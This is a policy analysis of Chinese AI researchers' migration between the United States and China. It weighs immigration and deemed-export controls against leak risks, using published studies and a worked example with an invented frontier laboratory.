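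Stay rates in AI are higher. An article on Good Authority, a political science site, reports that around 90 percent of people who finished AI PhDs in 2018 took their first job in the United States, about the same as in 2014. More than 80 percent were still there after five years, and the rate for Chinese graduates was higher. In every year from 2005 to 2018, about 10 percent of new Chinese computer science PhDs said they planned to leave.

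These figures mostly predate the worst of the tension with China. The best evidence for later years is Sheehan and Zhuang's follow-up of the 2019 tracker, which had a sample of 675 researchers. Exactly 100 of them had first degrees from China and worked or studied at American institutions. By late 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had moved to Chinese ones and 3 were elsewhere. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors.

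This study follows named people forward from a fixed date, so growth in China's universities can't distort it. But it covers only 100 people, so the true share leaving for China could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 18 percent. It also has no comparison group, such as Indian researchers from the same conference, to show whether ten departures is a lot.

A stay rate counts each of the hundred people equally, but the ten who went to China had unusual influence. Two founded companies, two became leaders at large technology firms and five became professors at top universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, had earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon. He started Moonshot AI in 2023, and its Kimi models are among the best that anyone can download.

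### Departures and fear

Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Caught in the Crossfire*, tracked departures of scientists of Chinese descent through the institutions listed on their papers. They also surveyed about 1,300 such scientists with tenured or tenure-track posts at American universities. According to a summary of the 2023 version by SCCEI, a Stanford research centre, departures rose by 75 percent after the China Initiative began in 2018, and two-thirds of those who left went to China. In the survey, 61 percent had considered leaving the country and 45 percent avoided applying for federal grants.

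The stay rate can remain high even when departures rise by 75 percent, because departures start from a low level. Suppose a country has 50,000 Chinese scientists and 400 leave each year. If that number rises by 75 percent to 700, the annual departure rate rises only from 0.8 to 1.4 percent. After five years at the higher rate, about 93 percent of the original group would still be there, compared with 96 percent at the lower rate. Departures can also rise just because there are more scientists who could leave.

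The survey answers are harder to interpret. Scientists can think about leaving without doing so, and most of them intended to stay. Worried scientists may have been more likely to respond, and the survey did not ask scientists of other backgrounds the same questions. The answer about grants may matter more, since a professor who stops applying for federal money can lose much of her research without appearing in a count of departures.

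### Students who choose another country

Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024) studied people who might never have come to the United States in *Building a Wall Around Science*. They collected the online CVs of 129,223 science and engineering students who began doctorates around the world between 2008 and 2019, and used names to identify the ethnically Chinese students. They then compared how the destinations of Chinese and other students changed after 2016, when relations between the United States and China began to worsen.

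The chance that a Chinese student enrolled in the United States fell by 3.5 percentage points relative to other students. The economists call this a 15 percent decline, because 24 percent of the whole sample enrolled there. The fall was larger, 5.7 points, among Chinese students whose earlier degrees came from top universities. Enrolment in other English-speaking countries rose by 2.2 points, but enrolment in China did not rise. The economists roughly estimate that, as a result, 5,760 students from China went without an American doctorate between 2016 and 2019.

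Among 50,890 graduates of American universities, Chinese graduates also became 3.6 percentage points less likely after 2016 to take their first job in the United States. This was a small drop from a high level, as 85 percent of the whole sample took their first job there.

People who post detailed CVs online publish more than those who don't, so these students may not be typical. The data also end in 2019, before Proclamation 10043 and the pandemic. Commentators may cite different versions of the study. Fortune (2024) quotes the first version, in which Chinese researchers in America became up to 6 percent less productive. In the May 2025 revision, the decline is 8 to 11 percent.

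The same study examined whether Chinese scientists still used American research by comparing how often papers by teams in China cited American and British work. After 2016, the American share of their references fell by 1.4 percentage points relative to the British share, a drop of about 6.5 percent from its usual level. For the most-cited recent work, the drop was 3.2 points. American teams cited Chinese research as much as before.

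Chinese scientists could still read the American papers, so the most likely explanation is that they had fewer colleagues and former students in the United States to tell them what was worth reading. An official who wants less knowledge to reach China would welcome that. But Chinese researchers who had relied on American work published about as much as before, at least until 2019. The clear fall in output was among ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States, who also became about 10 percent more likely to stop publishing altogether. In AI, though, a researcher who stops publishing could have joined a company that keeps its research secret.

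### Who built DeepSeek's models

*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) examines the careers of researchers at a successful Chinese laboratory. Zegart and Johnston used OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research, to look up 211 of the 223 people credited on DeepSeek's first five papers, and found career records for 201. Of these, 111 had worked or studied only at Chinese institutions. Another 49 had been at an American institution, but 31 of them for just a year.

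A June 2026 update from the Hoover Institution covers seven papers and 356 authors. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 (53.5 percent) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions, a share almost unchanged from the earlier analysis. Eighty had a past American affiliation.

Some individual records look wrong. The list of American institutions in the 2025 study includes a children's hospital, a cancer centre and several drug companies, which are unlikely places for a language-model researcher to have worked. OpenAlex has probably merged some authors with other scientists of the same name, which would make the group look more international than it is. Conversely, someone who took a master's degree in Boston but published nothing there would wrongly appear never to have left China.

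The author lists also include people outside the research team. The paper on DeepSeek's V2 model credits 156 people, including about 30 who labelled data and nearly 20 in business and compliance. Only ten of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers had purely Chinese careers, so the core team seems to have had more foreign experience than the listed authors as a whole.

Zegart and Johnston conclude that the United States trains such people and fails to keep them. The update reports that 70 percent of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China. But that figure can't measure how many Chinese researchers return, because anyone who writes papers for a Chinese company is probably in China. A Chinese graduate who stayed at Google had almost no chance of being in the sample. Sheehan and Zhuang began with people in the United States, and nearly all of them had stayed. Their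 study is the better guide to departures, while the DeepSeek study is better evidence of how much a Chinese laboratory can do with people who never left China.

### Moves in 2026

Nobody appears to publish a regular count of moves between American and Chinese AI laboratories, so the newest evidence is patchy. *The returnees* (Liu, 2026) describes a growing number of AI researchers going back to China. *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one researcher in China had made the opposite move. That comparison seems to cover foreigners who moved to China, not Chinese people who returned, so both reports can be true.

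More than 100 senior engineers and executives left China's big internet companies in the year to November 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). Most went to other Chinese employers, so the figure is not evidence of a wave of returns to China. For example, nearly 70 specialists left the team that builds ByteDance's main models, and about 30 of them joined Tencent. The report's pay figures are more useful. Top specialists were paid up to 20 million yuan (about $2.8 million) a year, several times the signing bonuses that the Qiming recruitment programme reportedly offered in 2023, so companies may now be making stronger offers than the government.

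### Telling the causes apart

A Chinese researcher might leave California because she fears investigation or can't renew her visa, because a company in Beijing offers her a better job, or because her parents are getting old. Often several of these reasons apply at once. Sheehan and Zhuang mention visa delays, searches of researchers' phones and laptops, and scarce flights, but also the chance to do frontier work in China in one's own language. A study can sometimes show what changed the decisions of a group, but it can't measure how much each reason contributed to one person's decision.

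Simple counts of departures can't show whether immigration and deemed-export rules caused researchers to leave. In the years after 2018, prosecutors also charged Chinese scientists, China's laboratories got much better, and the pandemic disrupted people's plans. Surveys ask about motives directly, but respondents may give the reason that is most in the news.

Flynn and colleagues learn more about the cause by looking at where students went. Enrolment rose in other English-speaking countries rather than in China, which suggests that better opportunities in China were not the main cause. The decline was also larger in Republican-leaning states than in Democratic ones. Chinese universities appealed equally to applicants to both groups of states, so something in the United States must explain the difference. Students of Chinese descent with no Chinese education also became less likely to come.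 The economists attribute most of the decline to perceived hostility, because the decline began before the main policies of 2018 and earlier research had found no rise in student visa refusals.

The timing is less convincing for the first year, because students who started in autumn 2016 had mostly applied the previous winter, long before Donald Trump won the election. Something else may have started the decline. The evidence on applications comes from only two universities, one in each kind of state. Still, for students up to 2019, the study makes a fairly good case that conditions in America mattered more than offers from China.

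According to City AM, nearly 70 percent of NeurIPS researchers with first degrees from China were working or studying there in 2025, roughly double the share in 2019. Better laboratories and higher pay in China probably explain much of the change. But American restrictions also tightened in those years, and no published research design separates their effect from that of laboratories and pay.

Proclamation 10043 could help measure the effect of American restrictions, because it treats graduates of military-linked universities differently from graduates of similar universities, while employers in Beijing recruit from both. If the first group became much less likely than the second to go to America after 2020, the restriction would be the likely cause. For people already in the country, a similar test could compare how many winners and losers of the H-1B lotteries were in China five years later.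 To measure the pull of Chinese offers, researchers could compare people just under and just over the age limit of a recruitment programme. Personal reasons are the hardest to isolate. They probably explain many departures in an ordinary year but change too slowly to explain a sudden rise.

### Controls when most researchers train in China

American visa and deemed-export rules can affect only people who come to the United States or want to, so they could not have affected the 145 DeepSeek authors whose careers were entirely in China. Hsiao (2026), in *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline*, reports the study's argument that this is why visa curbs and export controls alone can no longer close the talent gap.

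The 80 authors with American experience make up about 30 percent of those with known careers and are the most cited people in the group. Excluding them might have hurt DeepSeek out of proportion to their number. But it would have been hard to pick them out years in advance from the many thousands of Chinese students who came and stayed. Those who have returned can also teach colleagues who never left, as Qian Xuesen did with China's first rocket engineers.

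Sending Chinese researchers home would now help China more than it once would have. In 2020 MacroPolo calculated that if every top researcher of Chinese origin had to leave the United States, the country would lose 29 percent of its top researchers and China would more than double its own, but the United States would still be ahead. Carnegie China's 2025 figures put 34 percent of top researchers in the United States and 41 percent in China. If 38 percent of those in the United States still have first degrees from China, and all of them moved there, the United States would have about 21 percent of top researchers and China about 54 percent.

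A home-trained workforce also makes China's own travel limits more effective, because more of the people officials want to keep are already in the country. American controls have a narrower use against such a workforce. They can't stop Chinese researchers from becoming good enough to look for a particular unpublished method, but they can still keep it from a Chinese laboratory unless its own researchers find it.

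## A worked example for a frontier AI laboratory

Restricting foreign staff may keep an unpublished method from a Chinese laboratory, but it also slows down the American laboratory that invented it. AI companies don't publish the staff numbers that outsiders would need to compare the two effects, so the calculations below use an invented laboratory. Everything about it is an assumption except the waiting time:

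- It has 1,000 technical staff, and 350 of them are foreign persons under export law.
- The government requires a licence before a foreign person can see its training recipes, code or model weights. No general rule like this is in force in December 2026.
- An exception for partner countries covers 210 of the 350, and the other 140 need licences.
- Each licence takes 62 days, the Bureau of Industry and Security's average for all export licences in 2025.
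- Staff who are waiting for a licence can do no useful work.

As Just Security notes, the EAR's existing exceptions for partner countries don't cover Chinese nationals, so most of the 140 would probably be Chinese.

### What licences would cost

The 140 people would lose 8,680 staff-days (140 × 62), or about 24 person-years. That is 2.4 percent of the laboratory's technical work for the year. Without the partner-country exception, all 350 would have to wait, and the loss would be 21,700 staff-days, about 59 person-years or almost 6 percent of the year's work.

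In practice some of their work would not need a licence, and BIS would refuse some of them. For the first year, the loss is:

person-years lost = b × N × (d + r(365 − d)) / 365

Here N is the number of people who need licences, d is the wait in days, r is the share BIS refuses, and b is the share of their work that needs the licence. The formula assumes that the laboratory keeps the people BIS refuses, on other work, until the end of the year. With 140 people and 62 days, it gives these losses in person-years:

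| Share refused | All their work needs a licence | Half does | A quarter does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 12 | 6 |
| 10% | 35 | 18 | 9 |
| 30% | 59 | 29 | 15 |
| Everyone | 140 | 70 | 35 |

This laboratory would lose about one person at BIS's 2020 refusal rate for Chinese nationals, which was under 1 percent. Shepardson reports that the government denied or returned 30.1 percent of all China-related applications in fiscal 2022. At that rate the laboratory would lose 42 people, though the rate also covers shipments of goods, and a company can resubmit a returned application. The bottom row is also possible, since BIS already presumes denial when companies apply to export quantum technology to China.

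Licensing delays matter as much as refusals. If licences took 180 days, as many exporters reported to CSIS, the basic loss would rise from 24 person-years to 69. *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (Zheng, 2026) reports that 31 percent of companies in the US-China Business Council's survey had licences pending for one to two years. A surge of applications from AI companies could lengthen the waits further. This laboratory alone would add 140 applications to a system that processed 942 deemed-export applications in 2021.

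Most of the lost time comes from making existing staff wait. If BIS exempted them, as it did for quantum companies, and a fifth of the 140 were new each year, only 28 people a year would have to wait, and the laboratory would lose less than 5 person-years a year. But if a sudden order left the laboratory without any of the 350 for 18 days, the length of the June 2026 shutdown, it could lose 17 person-years.

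Person-years are a crude measure. If one of the 140 is the only person who understands a piece of code, her absence can hold up a whole team. If the laboratory is short of chips rather than people, losing a few researchers for two months may hardly slow it.

### When a control pays for itself

A control is worth having, on this simple test, if it protects more months of the laboratory's lead than it uses up:

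p × L > 12 × s

In this formula, p is the fall in the yearly probability of a serious leak, L is the months of lead lost to such a leak, and s is the fraction by which the control slows the laboratory's work.

If a control lowers the annual probability of a leak by 0.1, and a leak would set the laboratory back six months, the control saves the laboratory an average of 0.6 months a year. The control is worthwhile if it slows work by less than 5 percent, which is equivalent to losing 0.6 months a year. A 3 percent slowdown would lose 0.36 months, while an 8 percent slowdown would lose 0.96 months.

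If losing 1 percent of staff time slows the laboratory by 1 percent, licensing the 140 staff delays it by 0.29 months in the first year, and licensing all 350 delays it by 0.71 months. Whether licensing passes the test therefore depends on the partner-country exception, as long as licences for British and Canadian staff would prevent few leaks. But if BIS approves nearly everyone, 0.1 is a generous estimate of what licensing achieves.

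The test also leaves out two considerations. A laboratory slowed by the control loses ground to its American competitors as well as to China, so the control is less attractive to the company than to the government. On the other hand, someone who steals a model that is good at finding software flaws can do damage immediately, even if China would have had an equally good model a few months later.

### How quickly the know-how goes out of date

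A laboratory usually can't lose much more of a lead through a leak than it has. The best open-weight models (those anyone can download) are Chinese, so how far they trail the best American models gives a rough idea of the American lead.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first matched the best open-weight model's score on a broad index. On 3 December, that lag was 93 days. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) reports a lag of six to seven months for cybersecurity. An older comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of eight to ten months on tests with private questions and four to six months on public tests, perhaps because developers can train their models for tests they have seen.

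| Measure of the lead | Months | Slowdown at which a control stops paying, if it cuts leak probability by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Broad index, December 2026 | 3 | 2.5% |
| Average since January 2026 | 4 | 3.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 | 5% to 5.8% |
| Private tests | 8 to 10 | 6.7% to 8.3% |

With a three-month lead, licensing the 140 only just passes. The average licence also takes two-thirds of the 93-day lag to obtain, so by the time BIS lets an engineer see how her company trained its latest model, a Chinese laboratory may be only a month from releasing one as good.

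Raschka acknowledges that laboratories may have had better models in private, so comparing public models probably understates the lead. If a company finishes a model three months before releasing it, an insider could give away a six-month lead instead of a three-month one. Six months is therefore a reasonable assumption for a leak from inside, but it is probably too high for any single method.

A Chinese laboratory also needs chips to use what it learns, so the United States would keep part of its lead even if every training recipe leaked. According to Just Security, the United States had about 74 percent of the world's high-end AI computing capacity in 2025 and China had 14 percent. Staheli (2026) told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, that chip controls had been reasonably effective at keeping Chinese models behind, though the gap was narrowing.

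Knowing how to organise a large training project, and how to tell early that it is going wrong, stays useful much longer than knowing a particular set of training settings, because it can help with the next project too. Someone who remembers last year's settings can help a rival reach last year's frontier, but the frontier keeps moving. The newsletter Interconnects AI describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up" because the closed ones keep moving on to harder tasks.

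### Leaks that don't need foreign staff

Chinese laboratories can learn a lot from American models without hiring anyone who built them, by training their own models on the American models' answers (distillation). Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models. By October, Anthropic had attributed at least 44.8 million exchanges to Chinese companies, mostly to Alibaba, according to SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*.

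The NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA believe that distillation is the core of how six Chinese companies develop AI, and they set out their evidence in a September 2026 advisory. Moonshot, for example, used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. But the agencies infer that distillation is central from the size and sophistication of the campaigns, and these don't show how good the Chinese models would have been without it. SCSP, a think tank, notes that test scores can't separate copying from genuine Chinese progress. In its own chart, the gap between the United States and China grew from roughly 3 points in January 2025 to 9 that November, while distillation was already under way.

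Companies can reduce leaks through distillation without asking about anyone's nationality. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that new methods have cut the data distillers collect by about 90 to 99 percent.

Chinese laboratories can also buy American training data. Dagher (2026), in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, describes American firms that build specialised data for AI companies and sell it to Chinese ones, and argues that policymakers have ignored this trade while concentrating on chips. *Forbes* put the six largest Chinese laboratories' spending on data labelling in general at about $500 million a year, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. Nobody has separated out the spending on the more valuable part, the simulated tasks on which models practise.

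Suppliers disagree about whether to make these sales. Mercor, one of the largest, plans to open an office in Asia next year and win more customers there, including Chinese model developers (The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*). Its competitor Scale AI refuses to sell to Chinese laboratories. Fenkell (2026), in *Training Data Is a National Security Asset*, explains on Scale's behalf that the data shows where American capabilities are heading. This is plausible because a laboratory orders data for the skills it wants its next model to have. But Scale would also benefit if the government stopped its competitors from selling to Chinese laboratories.

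Hackers can steal the same data. In March 2026 a group called Lapsus$ claimed to have taken four terabytes from Mercor, including source code and video interviews with experts. ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* reports an asking price of $1 million, less than the $1.5 million Mercor pays its contractors every day. A laboratory could vet all its employees and still lose secrets this way. Its researchers may also publish a method, which export rules deliberately allow.

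These other routes make controls on staff less valuable. Suppose that a secret has a 0.1 chance of leaking through foreign staff in a year and a 0.5 chance of leaking another way. The chance that it leaks at all is 0.55 (1 − 0.9 × 0.5). A perfect control on foreign staff lowers this only to 0.5, so p is 0.05 instead of 0.1. With six months at stake, the control justifies a slowdown of at most 2.5 percent. For a secret that can leak only through staff, such as an unwritten lesson from a failed training run, the full 0.1 still applies.

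### Four designs compared

The laboratory or the government could restrict access in several ways. The table uses a separate assumption about how much each design would slow the work:

- **Blanket nationality bar:** none of the 350 foreign persons may work on frontier models, which takes away half of what they do.
- **Individual licences:** the 140 wait 62 days, BIS refuses 10 percent, and half their work needs a licence.
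- **Tiered vetting:** checks become stricter as access increases, and limits on sharing slow everyone by 3 percent.
- **Protecting weights only:** the laboratory locks down the weight files and changes little else, which slows it by 0.5 percent.

| Design | Slowdown | Months lost a year | Fall in leak probability needed if a leak costs 6 months | If it costs 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blanket bar | 17.5% | 2.1 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
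| Individual licences | 1.8% | 0.21 | 0.035 | 0.07 |
| Tiered vetting | 3% | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Weights only | 0.5% | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Nobody knows how often insiders leak. Linwei Ding's conviction and the unproven charge against Abdulrahman Alfozan are two public cases. If we assume four laboratories from 2022 through 2026, that is 0.1 cases per laboratory per year. The true rate could be much higher, since careful spies don't get caught, or lower for the secrets that matter most.

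At anything like that rate, the blanket bar is far from justified, because it would have to prevent more than three times as many leaks as the public cases suggest take place. It also would not cover citizens and green card holders, such as Alfozan. The bar makes sense only if foreign intelligence services are already inside most laboratories and rely mainly on foreign staff.

Licences need to prevent far fewer leaks to justify their cost, but they may not prevent even that many. If BIS picked out spies no better than chance, refusing 10 percent of applicants would remove 10 percent of the risk. The risk from those 140 people would have to be 0.35 a year for that reduction to justify the cost. Otherwise, BIS would have to be much better than chance at spotting spies, or its licence conditions would have to prevent leaks by the people it approved.

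To be justified, tiered vetting would need to stop 60 percent of leaks at the 0.1 rate if each leak set the laboratory back six months. It could do this because it covers Americans too. If each leak set the laboratory back only three months, vetting would not be justified even if it stopped every leak. Most of the assumed slowdown from vetting comes from limits on sharing, so the laboratory could apply those limits only to the 100 people with the most sensitive access. If that reduced the slowdown to 0.3 percent, vetting would be about as easy to justify as protecting the weights.

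Protecting the weights is justified under almost any assumption, because few researchers need the raw files. It does not protect the training recipe, so the strongest combination in this example is to lock down the weights and closely vet a small group. The government could also require licences for a specific technology that it had good reason to keep from a specific country.

### When AI does more of the research

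Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the best closed models could handle software tasks that would take a person 8 to 12 hours, and that open-weight models could handle tasks of the same length about four months later. The calculation for immigration and deemed-export controls changes as models take over more of a laboratory's research.

The weights become more valuable, since a rival that steals them and has the chips to run them also gets a workforce of capable researchers. If AI agents design and run most experiments, the lessons will be recorded in logs and code, and a researcher who leaves may remember only the main results. Both changes are reasons to favour protecting files over restricting people.

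It is harder to predict whether a laboratory will lose more or less by excluding foreign staff. If agents can do a barred researcher's job, the laboratory loses little without her. But if she directs 20 agents and has better judgement than her colleagues about what the agents should try, it loses more than it would today. Delays will almost certainly do more harm. If research goes twice as fast, a 62-day wait for a licence will hold up as much progress as a 124-day wait does now.

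### The case for a government-secured project

Some people think a private laboratory can never be secure enough, whatever rules apply to its staff. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) describes all the frontier laboratories as "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning the Chinese Communist Party has agents or access there. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing model weights. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

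Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects something like this to happen anyway. *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness*, compares AI with the early work on the atomic bomb, when other scientists ignored Leo Szilard's appeals for secrecy until experimental results convinced them. On this view, officials who wait for consensus will secure the laboratories only after the most important secrets have leaked.

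The argument is strongest if AI soon speeds up AI research. A three-month lead might then mean a far more capable model, so counting months would greatly understate the harm from a leak. Suppose a secured project cut the yearly probability of a leak from 0.5 to 0.1, and a leak did as much harm as losing 12 months of lead at today's pace. The project would gain an average of 4.8 months a year, enough to justify a slowdown of 40 percent.

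It might well slow the work by more than that. LawAI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025), a study of emergency hiring, points out that a national security project would often need clearances that only US citizens can get. If 150 of the invented laboratory's 650 US persons were green card holders, it would lose them as well as the 350 foreign persons, or half its technical staff. Even the government's expedited hiring routinely takes three to six months, so the laboratory could not replace them quickly.

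Los Alamos was less strict than this about citizenship, but strict in most other ways. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes how scientists and their families lived in government housing while officials monitored their communications and kept working groups apart. The laboratory still employed two Soviet spies, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall. A modern version would need to exempt the best foreign researchers from its citizenship rules, and vet both them and the Americans better than the Manhattan Project did.

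Some supporters of a national effort reject the comparison with the Manhattan Project. An article in Lawfare argues that such a narrow project would be a strategic mistake and recommends the Apollo programme as a model instead, because it drew on a much larger part of American society.

### The case for openness

Advocates of openness argue that if rivals will match a model in about four months, a laboratory that excludes foreign researchers gives up people who could have worked on many future models to protect one that will soon be out of date. The Corson panel's "security by accomplishment" was the same idea, and it fits AI better than most technologies because AI advances so quickly.

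Secrecy can also reduce American influence abroad. Lohn (2026) told the same commission in April that American companies once led in both open and closed models but have lost the lead in open models to China. He said that cheap Chinese models now undercut American AI services and weaken the leverage the United States would otherwise have as the world's supplier. Even major American companies use the Chinese models, because they can run them on their own servers without sending sensitive data to another firm.

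Open models also help people whom companies have little reason to serve. Mozilla, which makes open-source software and has an interest in the argument, gives the example of a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with no real commercial market.

These are good reasons to publish many methods and release ordinary models. They are much weaker for a model that can find serious flaws in other people's software, and a company can't take back the weights once it has published them. The open-weight lag in cybersecurity is six to seven months, longer than the four-month average, and defenders can use that time to fix the flaws.
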